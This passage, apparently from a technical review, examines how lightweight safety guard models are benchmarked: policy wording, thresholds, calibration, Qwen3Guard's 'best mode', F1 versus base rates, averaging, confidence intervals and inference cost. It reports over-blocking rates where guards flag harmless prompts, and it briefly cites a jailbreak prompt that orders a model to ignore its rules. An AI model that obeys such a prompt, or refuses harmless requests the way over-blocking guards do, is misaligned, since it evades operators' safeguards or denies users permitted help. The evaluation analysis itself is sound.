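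Alibaba-AAIG and Artificial Analysis gave the same two guards different policies. For ShieldGemma, Alibaba-AAIG used the risk standards in the ShieldGemma paper, while Artificial Analysis wrote a single guideline called "No Dangerous Content", which covers more than ShieldGemma's four advertised categories. For gpt-oss-safeguard, Alibaba-AAIG used its own annotation rules, while Artificial Analysis wrote a policy with definitions, six worked examples and an exemption for sensitive topics that come up in education, news or fiction.

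Artificial Analysis used each policy unchanged on all three of its test sets, so it could not fit the wording to the labels of any one set. However, the rules it gave to different guards do not match each other:

- Granite Guardian's criterion lists jailbreak attempts as harmful, while the other two policies do not mention them.
- ShieldGemma's guideline leaves out sexual content, while the other two prohibit some kinds of it.

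A prompt that only orders the main model to ignore its rules is therefore harmful under Granite Guardian's instructions and arguably safe under the other two. The wording may explain part of any difference between these guards' scores. NVIDIA's guards, by contrast, ran on NVIDIA's own documented instructions, which gave them an advantage over guards that had to work from an outsider's policy. NVIDIA is Artificial Analysis's partner, though Artificial Analysis says it carried out the work independently.

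ShieldGemma-9B's scores on SimpleSafetyTests suggest how large such effects can be. Its F1 is 83.7 in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and 95.7 in *YuFeng-XGuard*. Llama Guard 3 (8B) and WildGuard, which have built-in policies, each score 99.5 in both papers, so the prompts and labels were probably the same. The 12-point difference most likely comes from the guideline ShieldGemma received or from how the evaluators turned its answer into a verdict.

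Published scores for gpt-oss-safeguard-20B on ToxicChat also vary, from 71.0 to 79.9. The highest comes from OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), which used a short prompt adapted from the company's internal policies. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) report 74.0 in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, where they tested their own guards, Polyglot-DC, and gave gpt-oss-safeguard the same policy. Alibaba-AAIG reports the lowest score.

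Policy does not explain all of this spread. Llama Guard 4, which has built-in rules, also scores about 8 points lower on ToxicChat in Alibaba-AAIG's comparison than in Manohararajah and Thangarasa's, so Alibaba-AAIG may have prepared the data differently. The 6-point gap between the other two scores more likely reflects the policy, although the guard may also have done different amounts of reasoning. For comparison, OpenAI gained only 4 points on ToxicChat by training the original gpt-oss-20B to apply policies.

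OpenAI also changed the policy to suit the test set. On its own 2022 moderation set, it used its internal safety policies, one of them adapted, and the 20B guard scored 82.9. With other people's policies, the same guard scored 80.5 and 78.5. A company that made a test set is well placed to write a policy that matches its labels.

A guard may not follow the policy it is given. OpenAI gave its guards several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the verdict was right under every one. The 20B guard was correct on 43.6% of items and the 120B guard on 46.3%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these figures. For example, a guard that was right 85% of the time on each of five policies would be right on all five for about 44% of items, if its errors were independent.

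Alibaba-AAIG tested whether guards respond to changes in the rules. When it added new rules for an online shop, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B caught 64% of the violations and almost never flagged anything else. When it widened or narrowed existing categories, the same guard caught 95% of the violations, but 48% of its flags were wrong, as would happen if it mostly ignored the new exemptions. YuFeng-XGuard had a higher F1 on both tests, but its developers built the tests and trained it on changing rules. Even so, 35% of its flags were wrong on the second test. An operator who narrows a category in the written policy should check that the guard lets the exempted content through.

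### From a probability to a verdict

Before a guard writes its first word, it computes a score for every token it could write. An evaluator can read the scores of the two label tokens, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and ignore the rest. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn these scores into a probability in this way:

p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

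Here z is the raw score of each token. Equal scores give "unsafe" a probability of 50%, and a score higher by 1 gives it 73%. Choosing the more likely of the two words is therefore the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

This method always returns a number, which can hide the failures described above. Suppose a guard assigns a probability of 6% to "unsafe", 4% to "safe", and 90% to words that would begin a chatty reply. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the next paragraph.) The formula gives 60%, so the evaluator records a correct flag for a harmful prompt. If the evaluator had let the guard generate a reply, the parser would probably have found no verdict.

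For guards with many labels, the verdict also depends on whether the probabilities of the harmful categories are added up. YuFeng-XGuard picks one category and flags the text only if that category's probability reaches the threshold. If a prompt gets 40% for hacking, 30% for malicious code and 30% for "safe", the guard picks hacking. The prompt passes because 40% is below the threshold of 50%. An evaluator who added up the harmful categories would get 70% and flag it.

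The evaluator also has to decide how to set the threshold. The simplest option is to fix it in advance and use it on every test set. Alibaba-AAIG used the same two thresholds throughout, 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for replies. An operator can use a score obtained this way to predict performance at the same setting, provided that the developer did not choose the setting by looking at the test results.

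Some evaluators instead try every threshold on the test set and report the highest F1, as Neves and colleagues did for attack detectors. This score is an upper limit on what the guard could achieve, so comparing it with the score of a guard run at a fixed threshold favours the first guard. Operators cannot reproduce it because live traffic has no labels. Choosing the threshold on one set of labelled examples and testing on another avoids this problem.

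A third option is to measure the scores without choosing a threshold. The evaluator lowers the threshold from 1 to 0, plots precision against recall at each step, and calculates the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. A perfect guard gets 1. A guard that scores at random gets roughly the base rate, the share of harmful items in the set, which is about 0.07 on ToxicChat and 0.44 on XSTest. The area measures how well a guard ranks harmful items above harmless ones, but not how many errors it makes at the threshold the operator will use. Evaluators cannot calculate this area for a service that returns only a verdict.

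### How far to trust the probabilities

An operator who sets a threshold of 0.8 can expect at least 80% of flagged messages to be harmful only if the guard is well calibrated, meaning that its verdicts are right as often as its confidence implies. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested the calibration of nine guards on twelve public datasets.

They used the expected calibration error. The evaluator groups verdicts by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

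ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

N is the total number of verdicts and n_m is the number in group m. If a guard gave every verdict with 95% confidence and was right 80% of the time, its error would be 15 points.

Every guard had an average calibration error above 10 points, which Liu and colleagues regard as poor. The lowest averages were 14.4 points for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4 for replies, from another guard, MD-Judge. On prompts, the first Llama Guard averaged 28.5 points and Llama Guard 3 averaged 16.1. Most guards were overconfident. On WildGuard's own test prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence.

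If nearly all of a guard's probabilities lie close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changes few verdicts, so the operator may have to look for a useful setting between, say, 0.99 and 1.

Some of the measured calibration error may come from the labels. WildGuard's error was 12.0 points on Aegis but 33.8 on the OpenAI Moderation set. The Qwen team found that WildGuard's verdicts match the Aegis labels well but are too strict for the OpenAI Moderation labels. When a guard confidently applies a stricter policy than the annotators did, the calculation treats it as overconfident. An operator whose policy is as strict as WildGuard's might find its probabilities more reliable than the study suggests.

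Liu and colleagues also tried two corrections that don't require retraining the guard. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant fitted to labelled examples, which makes the probabilities less extreme but doesn't change which label is more likely. Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples, because it estimates the guard's bias towards one label from an input with no content and then corrects for it. Contextual calibration worked better for prompts and temperature scaling for replies.

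The study predates Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, so its results are weak evidence about current guards. Alibaba-AAIG describes YuFeng-XGuard's confidence scores as calibrated, but its main comparison reports only F1, which does not measure calibration. Operators who depend on a threshold should measure calibration on their own labelled traffic.

### The middle label and best-mode scoring

The Qwen team had few examples that people had marked as borderline for Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", so it used disagreements between models to find more. It split the training data in half and trained strict and loose models on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each group of models then labelled the half it had not seen. The team marked an item "controversial" when the strict and loose verdicts conflicted. The label therefore marks text whose verdict depends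 on the mix of training data, which may not be the text that people would argue about.

Strict mode, which counts "controversial" as harmful, scores higher on some test sets, and loose mode scores higher on others. For its headline averages, the Qwen team used "best mode", which takes the higher of the two scores on each set. The next table compares this with using one mode throughout on the seven sets of English prompts. The single-mode averages are calculated from the team's scores for each set.

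| Guard | Strict throughout | Loose throughout | Best mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 84.7 | 84.6 | 88.1 |

PolyGuard, whose verdicts can be read only one way, averages 87.0 on the same sets. Both Qwen3Guard models score higher than that in best mode but lower in either single mode. The 0.6B model is less than a tenth of PolyGuard's size.

Best mode favours guards with a middle label because the evaluator chooses between two readings of that label after seeing which one better fits the test labels. The resulting average can never be lower than that of the better single mode, and it will usually be higher even if the middle label is not very informative. This amounts to tuning a threshold on the test set by choosing between two settings, a choice that guards with two labels don't have.

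In the Qwen team's own experiment, a 4B model trained without the middle label averaged 85.8 on the English prompts. A version with the label averaged 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode, but 89.4 in best mode. The middle label therefore improved the average only when the evaluator could switch modes between sets.

The label could still help an operator who knows that its own policy is permissive. That operator would choose loose mode, which on ToxicChat would have raised the 4B model's F1 from 71.1 without the label to 80.9. But the operator has to choose before seeing the results, and the choice then applies to all of its traffic.

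The scoring method matters much less for replies. Qwen3Guard-8B averages 83.9 on English replies in best mode, 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, all above the 79.9 average of WildGuard, the strongest competitor.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa adopted the three labels and best-mode scoring for Polyglot-DC. This is fair when they compare their guards with Qwen3Guard, which can also be scored two ways, but less fair to Llama Guard 4, which outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". Their 4B guard scores 13 points higher than Llama Guard 4 on English prompts. Best-mode scoring added about 4 points to Qwen3Guard's average, so it probably does not account for the whole difference.

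Their false-alarm figures are harder to interpret because it is unclear whether "flagged as unsafe" includes "controversial". The 4B Polyglot-DC guard flagged 7.2% of the hardest harmless prompts in OR-Bench as unsafe, while Qwen3Guard-4B flagged 82.2%. If "controversial" is not included, a guard could get a low false-alarm rate from loose mode and a high F1 on other sets from strict mode, but an operator could not get both at once. Reporting F1 and false alarms for each mode would settle the question.

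## How verdicts become one score: F1, base rates and averages

The evaluator counts the guard's correct and incorrect verdicts. Most guard papers report an F1 score for each test set and an average over the sets. F1 changes with the share of harmful items in a set, even if the guard is just as good at detecting them. The average also depends on which sets the evaluator chose.

### The same guard at different base rates

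F1 can be written in terms of recall (R), the false positive rate (f) and the base rate (π):

F1 = 2πR / (π(1 + R) + (1 − π)f)

Adding more harmless items of the same kind to a test set lowers precision, because the guard has more harmless items to flag by mistake, and this lowers F1 too. Recall and the false positive rate do not change. The table shows this for a guard that flags 90% of harmful items and 5% of harmless ones. The last column is for a guard that flags everything.

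| Share of harmful items | Precision | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 7% (as in ToxicChat) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

If an operator chose this guard for its F1 of 0.92 and ran it on traffic that is 1% harmful, about 85% of the messages it flagged would be harmless.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports measurements from outside content moderation. One detector had an average precision of 0.955 on two collections in which at least 82% of the items were targets. On a third collection, where only 10.5% were targets, its precision was 0.183. A calculation from the base rate predicted 0.177.

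### High scores without discrimination

F1 has no term for true negatives, so a guard can get a respectable score without telling harmful items from harmless ones. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found this problem in R-Judge, a test in which a model judges whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish the two kinds of record to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best at recognising safe records but scored only 0.702.

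They also report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless items that the model passes. By this measure o3-mini scores 0.76 and the constant answer scores 0.50.

Kang and colleagues' results for code generation contain a more extreme case. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 50.0 in its 1B version and 13.8 in its 8B version. If half of these items are harmful, as in the benchmark overall, the published scores imply that the 1B model flagged 52% of the harmful items and 56% of the harmless ones, which is no better than chance. The 8B model flagged only 7.5% of the harmful items, but also only about 1% of the harmless ones. Neither would be much use for checking code, but a flag from the 8B model is at least evidence that an item is harmful.

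In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested general-purpose models as moderators on seven public sets, each with about 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. Llama 3.1 (8B) flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo 2 (7B) flagged 10% and missed 54%. These error rates imply a higher F1 for Llama (about 0.67, against 0.59 for OLMo), but OLMo was more accurate (68% against 54%). OLMo also ranks higher on macro-F1, the measure Hu uses, which averages the F1 for harmful items with the F1 for harmless items. Guard papers normally give only the F1 for harmful items.

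### Sets with only one kind of item

If every item in a set is harmful, the guard cannot make a false positive. Precision is then always 1, and F1 depends only on recall:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 harmful prompts. A guard that misses one gets an F1 of 99.5, and each of the next few misses lowers the score by about another half point. Readers can therefore work out the number of misses from a published score. In the comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard*, seven of the 16 entries score 99.5, so each missed one prompt. A score of 97.4 means five misses, and 95.8 means eight.

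The formula also makes poor recall look better than it is. A guard that misses nearly half of an all-harmful set can still get an F1 of 0.70.

Sets for measuring over-blocking have the opposite problem. If every item is harmless, there can be no true positives, so F1 is zero or undefined for every guard. *RePolicy* (2026), which deals with guards for AI agents, sets F1 to zero when it is undefined. A guard that correctly passed every item in such a set would then get the same score as one that flagged them all.

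Alibaba-AAIG's F1 scores on the over-blocking set OR-Bench range from 5.8 to 41.9, so its version must contain some harmful prompts, though the paper does not give the share. Suppose 5% of the prompts are harmful and a guard catches 95% of those. If it also flags 80% of the harmless prompts, its F1 is 11. If it flags only 10% of them, its F1 is still 49. A low F1 on such a set may therefore come mostly from the small number of harmful prompts.

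The false positive rate is easier to interpret. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), a study of small detectors that read a language model's internal state, it is the share of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that a detector flags.

### Fourteen guards ranked by recall

Harsh and colleagues tested 14 guards on 79,331 items, of which 54.7% are harmful. They took 11,810 harmful items from BeaverTails and two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The other 67,521 items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text with toxicity scores from the Perspective API. They counted a text from this collection as harmful if its highest score was above 0.5 and as safe otherwise. All 35,938 safe items come from RealToxicityPrompts.

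The next table gives results for seven of the guards in percent, with Qwen Guard scored both ways. The paper does not list false positive rates, but they follow from its figures for recall and precision. (One of its charts shows more false positives for every guard except Qwen Guard, but that chart does not match the paper's own tables.)

| Guard | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
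|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard (4B), "controversial" as harmful | 84.0 | 46 | 75.6 | 68.9 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | 77.3 | 31 | 76.1 | 73.0 |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 68.8 | 25 | 72.6 | 71.8 |
| PoliteGuard (110M) | 58.7 | 54 | 57.8 | 52.5 |
| Qwen Guard (4B), "controversial" as safe | 46.8 | 7 | 61.3 | 69.9 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 45.5 | 12 | 58.6 | 66.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 33.3 | 11 | 46.8 | 61.2 |
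| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 24.9 | 7 | 38.0 | 58.8 |
| Flagging everything | 100 | 100 | 70.7 | 50.0 |

Flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.71, and only six of the 14 guards do better.

The safe items partly explain why. About 79% of them have toxicity scores between 0.3 and 0.5, so most are close to the line that separates them from the harmful ones. Each score is also an average of the toxicity of a prompt and its continuation, so if the guards were given only the prompts, some labels depend on text they were not given. Qwen Guard's false positive rate of 46% is therefore a poor guide to how often it would flag ordinary messages. Harsh and colleagues acknowledge that using a single source of safe items may bias the results.

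They also tried other toxicity cut-offs, which changed the base rate:

- At 0.3, 90.6% of all items count as harmful. Qwen Guard has the highest F1, at 0.82, but flagging everything would give 0.95.
- At 0.7, 24.4% count as harmful. Granite Guardian comes first with 0.55 and Qwen Guard falls to tenth with 0.49.

The base rate explains only part of the change, because a higher cut-off also leaves only the more obviously toxic texts in the harmful group. The rankings are roughly stable for recall but clearly not for F1, although Harsh and colleagues describe them as stable. They justify the cut-off of 0.5 by saying F1 peaks there, but in their results this is true for only three of the 14 guards. Even if it were true for all of them, a higher F1 at a different base rate would not show that the labels were better.

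### The case for and against ranking by recall

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall and defend that choice by pointing to the two most precise ones. ShieldGemma has 82% precision but misses 55% of the harmful items, and gpt-oss-safeguard has 81% precision but misses 75%. They argue that no level of precision makes up for catching only a quarter of harmful content, which is a fair objection to choosing a guard by precision alone.

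Because they prioritise recall, they also counted "controversial" as harmful. They argue that a production system has to either block or allow each message, so a third label does not help, and that catching more harmful content is worth the loss of precision. Counting the label as safe would have moved Qwen Guard from first place to tenth by recall, but raised its balanced accuracy slightly, from 68.9% to 69.9%. The two settings separate harmful items from safe ones about equally well, but the one that flags more ranks higher by recall.

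PoliteGuard, a small classifier that detects impolite text, flagged 59% of the harmful items and 54% of the safe ones, which is little better than chance. It still ranks above ShieldGemma by recall, which doesn't count false positives.

A ranking by recall also leaves out false positives. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guard adapted to a local language context, reports the false positive rate partly because the guard's developers found in deployment that false positives can raise maintenance costs.

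Hu combines the two kinds of error into an expected cost per message:

cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here λ is the number of false positives that the operator considers as bad as one miss. In Harsh and colleagues' figures for Qwen Guard, counting "controversial" as harmful catches another 37% of the harmful items but flags another 39% of the safe ones. How much worse a miss must be than a false positive to justify this depends on the base rate. If half of all messages are harmful, a miss only has to be slightly worse. At a base rate of 7%, it has to be about 14 times as bad, and at 1% about 100 times.

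An operator might well accept a ratio of 100 for instructions on self-harm, but probably not for profanity. The required ratio would be lower on ordinary traffic if Qwen Guard flagged fewer harmless messages there than in this benchmark. Among the general-purpose models Hu tested, OLMo had the lowest penalty for errors when at most 5% of content was harmful, although it missed more than half of that content. When a miss was penalized ten times as heavily as a false positive, models with lower miss rates did better.

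Some papers use F2 as a compromise between F1 and recall. *CourtGuard* (2026), for example, reports it for a guard that can adapt to new policies. F2 gives recall twice the weight of precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

On Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, a guard that flagged everything would get an F2 of 0.86, while the highest-scoring of the 14 guards, Qwen Guard, gets 0.80. A guard can therefore still get a high F2 by flagging everything when more than half of the items are harmful.

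### How the average depends on the choice of sets

Most guard developers calculate F1 separately for each test set and average the results with equal weight, which is called macro-averaging. *RePolicy*, for example, averages over six benchmarks with between 289 and 2,653 examples, so an item in the smallest has about nine times the weight of an item in the largest. Its software also records a pooled score, which is a single F1 calculated from the combined verdicts on all six.

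Pooling gives each item equal weight, so the largest source can dominate the score. RealToxicityPrompts supplies 85% of the items in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, while only 173 items concern suicide and self-harm. A guard that missed all 173 would lose 0.4 points of recall.

The pooled score can also hide a surprising result on one benchmark. Qwen Guard caught only 55% of the StrongREJECT prompts, while the next four guards caught all of them. Qwen Guard's misses lowered its overall recall by less than 0.2 points. In Alibaba-AAIG's tests, the same 4B model scored 99.8 on StrongREJECT in strict mode. One of the two teams may have made a mistake in preparing the prompts or reading the verdicts.

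Macro-averaging also has a problem, which Alibaba-AAIG's prompt results show. The first column below comes from *YuFeng-XGuard*. The other two averages are not in the paper but are calculated from its scores for each set. The last column also leaves out S-Eval, which YuFeng-XGuard's makers helped create and trained on.

| Guard | All ten sets | Without OR-Bench | Without OR-Bench and S-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
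| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 82.8 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B | 82.5 | 87.1 | 86.5 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 79.4 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose mode | 78.1 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 77.7 | 85.2 | 85.0 |

The ranking at the top depends on which test sets the evaluator includes. OR-Bench accounts for 3.2 of the 3.4 points by which YuFeng-XGuard-8B leads PolyGuard. Without OR-Bench, the top three guards are within 0.3 points of each other. If S-Eval is also removed, PolyGuard comes first. Compared set by set, YuFeng-XGuard-8B and PolyGuard each win four and tie on two.

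PolyGuard scores 10.3 on OR-Bench against 41.9 for YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which suggests that PolyGuard blocks many more harmless prompts. Leaving out OR-Bench hides that weakness, so PolyGuard is not necessarily the better guard. YuFeng-XGuard-8B also scores higher on XSTest, the other set in the comparison that tests for over-blocking, so an operator of a general chatbot could reasonably prefer it. Over-blocking should count in the comparison, but a separate false positive rate would show the size of the difference better than an F1 averaged with nine others.

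S-Eval and YuFeng-XGuard share an origin, which is a stronger reason to leave S-Eval out. However, an evaluator who does so should also leave out sets made by the developers of the other guards, and should choose the sets before seeing the results.

A simple check is to recalculate the ranking with each set left out in turn. Hu did this for the five models in the *Safety-Flag* ranking, and the order never changed. Those models were easier to rank because their scores differed more, with gaps of 3 to 20 points of macro-F1. Each of Hu's sets also contains roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, so no set had an unusually low F1 because of its base rate.

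### Sampling error

A test set is only a sample of the messages a guard might see, so a different sample would give a slightly different score. For a proportion such as accuracy, recall or the false positive rate, the usual estimate of this variation is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

Here p is the measured proportion and N is the number of items. If a guard classifies 90% of XSTest's 450 prompts correctly, the standard error is 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 87% to 93%.

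The intervals for the two kinds of error are wider because each is calculated from only some of the prompts. If the guard flags 10% of the 250 safe prompts, the interval for its false positive rate runs from about 7% to 14%. If it catches 90% of the 200 harmful ones, the interval for its recall runs from about 85% to 93%. Even on the much larger ToxicChat, a recall of 80% has a margin of about 4 points either way because only about 350 prompts are toxic.

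The usual formula gives any perfect score a standard error of zero, as if the guard could never miss a prompt. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead. For a perfect score on SimpleSafetyTests, 100 correct verdicts out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 100%. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

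F1 is not a simple average over items, so its confidence interval needs a different method, commonly the bootstrap. The evaluator draws items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, and then recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are also too narrow on small test sets, and they favour Bayesian methods for F-scores.

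Two guards being compared usually classify the same items, so the evaluator should use a paired test, which looks only at the items where one guard is right and the other is wrong. In an invented example, guard A is right on 90% of XSTest's 450 prompts. A alone is right on 20 prompts and guard B alone on 8, so A leads by 2.7 points. If the evaluator treats the two results as separate samples, the interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to 6.8 points, so the lead could be chance. The paired interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.0 points, which is reasonable evidence that A is better on prompts of this kind.

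For the same reason, readers comparing guards need intervals for the differences between pairs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that one error bar per model cannot in general show which models on a leaderboard really differ.

An evaluator can also report how often two models swap places in a ranking. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) did this for six models ranked by how often they produced harmful replies. A language model judged the replies, and its instructions were worded 12 different ways. The safest and least safe models almost always kept their places, while some in the middle changed order.

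The YuFeng-XGuard comparison gives no intervals. If each of its ten scores had a standard error of one point and the errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, as large as the gap between the 8B and 0.6B models. A paired test might still find a difference, but it would need the individual verdicts, not just the published averages. Such intervals would also cover only the choice of items within each set, and the choice of sets moved PolyGuard's position by much more.

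### What a fair results table would report

For each guard and test set, a fair table would include:

- the number of harmful and harmless items
- recall and the false positive rate, each with a confidence interval, at one fixed setting for all sets
- the number of unreadable verdicts and how the evaluator counted them
- the paired difference from the closest competitor, with its own interval
- a note if the guard's developer made the set or trained on data from the same source.

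If the evaluator also wants a single number, balanced accuracy is better than F1 for comparing sets with different base rates, although it treats both kinds of error as equally important. Any average across sets should come with the averages that result from leaving out each set in turn.

Hu released the verdict and confidence score for every item in *Safety-Flag*, so other researchers can run paired tests or try different averages without running the models again. Operators need only recall and the false positive rate to estimate precision at their own base rate, provided their traffic resembles the test items.

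## How inference cost is measured

Operators choose lightweight guards mainly because they cost less to run. They measure inference cost by latency and throughput. Latency is the time one request takes, which matters to the waiting user. Throughput is the number of requests a machine handles per second, which determines how many machines the operator has to pay for. Both depend on the guard's size, the length of its input and output, and the hardware and software that run it.

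### What one guard call consumes

A guard that is a language model first processes all the input tokens in parallel (prefill). It then generates output tokens one at a time (decoding), because each token depends on those before it.

During prefill, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × input tokens

(This leaves out the comparison of tokens with each other, which adds little when the input is short.) Prefill keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, so its speed depends mostly on how many operations the GPU can do per second.

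Decoding speed is usually limited by how fast the GPU can read its memory. To generate a token, the GPU has to read all the model's weights, but it does very little arithmetic with each one. The time per token is roughly the size of the weights divided by the memory read speed.

The memory must also hold a cache of intermediate results for every token so far, so that the guard does not have to recompute them. A typical 8B model needs about 0.15 MB of cache per token, or 120 MB for an 800-token request. A hundred such requests at once need 12 GB.

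The table gives an example for a 500-token input. It assumes 16-bit weights, which take two bytes per parameter, and a GPU that does 400 trillion operations per second and reads 3 trillion bytes per second. The GPU figures are rounded but realistic for an NVIDIA H100.

| | 8B guard | 0.6B guard |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 16 GB | 1.2 GB |
| Operations in prefill | 8 trillion | 0.6 trillion |
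| Time for prefill | 20 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Time for each further token | 5.3 ms | 0.4 ms |
| **One-token verdict** | **20 ms** | **1.5 ms** |
| **Verdict after 300 tokens of reasoning** | **1,620 ms** | **122 ms** |

Prefill produces the first output token, so a one-token verdict needs no separate decoding step. For the 8B guard, generating the 300 tokens of reasoning takes fewer operations than prefill (4.8 trillion versus 8 trillion) but 80 times as long.

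Output length can therefore matter more than parameter count. The 0.6B guard is slower than an 8B guard with a one-token verdict if the 0.6B guard writes more than about 46 extra tokens, and it takes six times as long if it writes 300 tokens of reasoning. Long inputs reverse this because prefill time grows with every input token. Above roughly 3,200 input tokens, the 8B guard is slower even if it writes one token and the 0.6B guard writes 300.

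*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compares models that check whether a web agent's actions break a written rule. Its operation counts for five models between 4B and 72B parameters all match the formula of 2 × parameters × tokens, with about 330 tokens.

The operation count is harder to interpret for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. For Qwen3 (235B), the published figure of 13.8 trillion operations is consistent with counting only the 22B parameters it uses per token. For Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17B of its 109B parameters per token, the published figure of 63.9 trillion only makes sense if all 109B are counted. The comparison therefore makes Scout appear to need several times more computation than it does. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models also use only some of their parameters per token, so their sizes of 20B and 120B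 overstate the computation they need.

Operation counts predicted latency poorly in the same tests. Qwen3 (235B) needed less than a third as many operations as Qwen2.5 (72B) but took 3,640 ms per example, compared with 205 ms. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 both have 8B parameters, yet Wen and colleagues timed them at 40 ms and 165 ms. ShieldGemma took 33 ms in its 2B version and only 45 ms in its 27B version. Differences in output length, number of GPUs and serving software could all contribute to such results.

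### Giving the verdict before or after the reasoning

*YuFeng-XGuard* gives its full verdict in the first token, so software can block or pass a message without waiting for an explanation. Generating an explanation still uses GPU time.

The model card's examples limit *SingGuard* to 256 tokens in fast mode and 1,024 in the default mode, which includes written reasoning. An 8B guard would take about 5.5 seconds to generate all 1,024 tokens on the GPU assumed above.

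In hybrid mode, the guard reasons only when its confidence in its first word is low. Suppose an 8B guard does so for 10% of messages and writes 300 more tokens each time. If those messages take 1.6 seconds and the rest take 20 ms, the average latency is about 180 ms. Reporting only the average hides the long waits, so a high percentile, such as the time within which 99% of requests finish, is more useful.

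Whether reasoning is worth the delay depends on the guard. *YuFeng-XGuard* compares its 8B guard with Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model of the same size, on the test in which an online shop adds new rules. Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 0.49 without reasoning and 0.92 with it. YuFeng-XGuard, whose developers built the test, reached 0.91 without reasoning first. Reasoning delays every request, while training a guard to apply changing rules is a one-time expense.

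*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models as guards with a simple prompt, a detailed one, and a detailed one that asked for reasoning. On attack prompts, GPT-4o took 1.0, 1.5 and 4.8 seconds respectively. Asking for reasoning lowered its F1 on four of the five attack sets, compared with the detailed prompt alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash also took about three times as long with reasoning, but its F1 rose on all five attack sets and fell from 0.96 to 0.82 on harmless prompts that only sound dangerous. Both models are old, so the ratios are more informative than the times in seconds.

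### Template length and prefix caching

Much of a guard model's input can be fixed instructions. If the policy and output format take up 400 tokens and the user's message takes up 100, 80% of the prefill tokens are the same for every message.

Prefix caching avoids most of this work. The serving software keeps the intermediate results for the shared text and computes only the rest. In the example, this cuts the arithmetic for the 8B guard from 20 ms to 4 ms. The GPU still has to read the weights once, which takes 5.3 ms, so the verdict arrives after about 5 ms.

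The software can reuse results only for text that comes before the user's message, because the results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. In the templates that Artificial Analysis published, gpt-oss-safeguard receives its policy first, so the results for the policy can be reused. NVIDIA's 8B guard receives its categories before the conversation and the output format after it, so only the results for the part before the conversation can be reused. Granite Guardian receives the message first and its criterion afterwards, so it has to process the criterion again for every message.

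An operator with a separate policy for each customer needs a separate cached prefix for each policy. *SingGuard* describes a different way to reduce computation for guards with many rules. The content goes before the rules, so the guard processes it once and then checks it against each rule separately and in parallel.

### Why latency and throughput can rank guards differently

Serving software can process several requests together, which is called batching. This makes decoding much more efficient because the GPU reads the weights once to write a token for every request in the batch. An 8B guard that reasons for 300 tokens handles about 0.6 requests per second when it processes them one at a time. In batches of 32, it handles about 12 per second, but each user waits roughly 2.5 seconds instead of 1.6.

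Batching helps much less with prefill than with decoding, because one 500-token input already keeps the arithmetic units busy. Batch size can therefore change which guard is the better choice. The next table compares the 8B guard, giving a one-token verdict, with a 0.6B guard that writes 100 tokens before its verdict. The figures use the same assumptions as before and include the time to read the cache.

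| | 8B, one-token verdict | 0.6B, 100 tokens first |
|---|---|---|
| Latency, one request at a time | 20 ms | 42 ms |
| Time to finish 16 requests together | 320 ms | about 100 ms |
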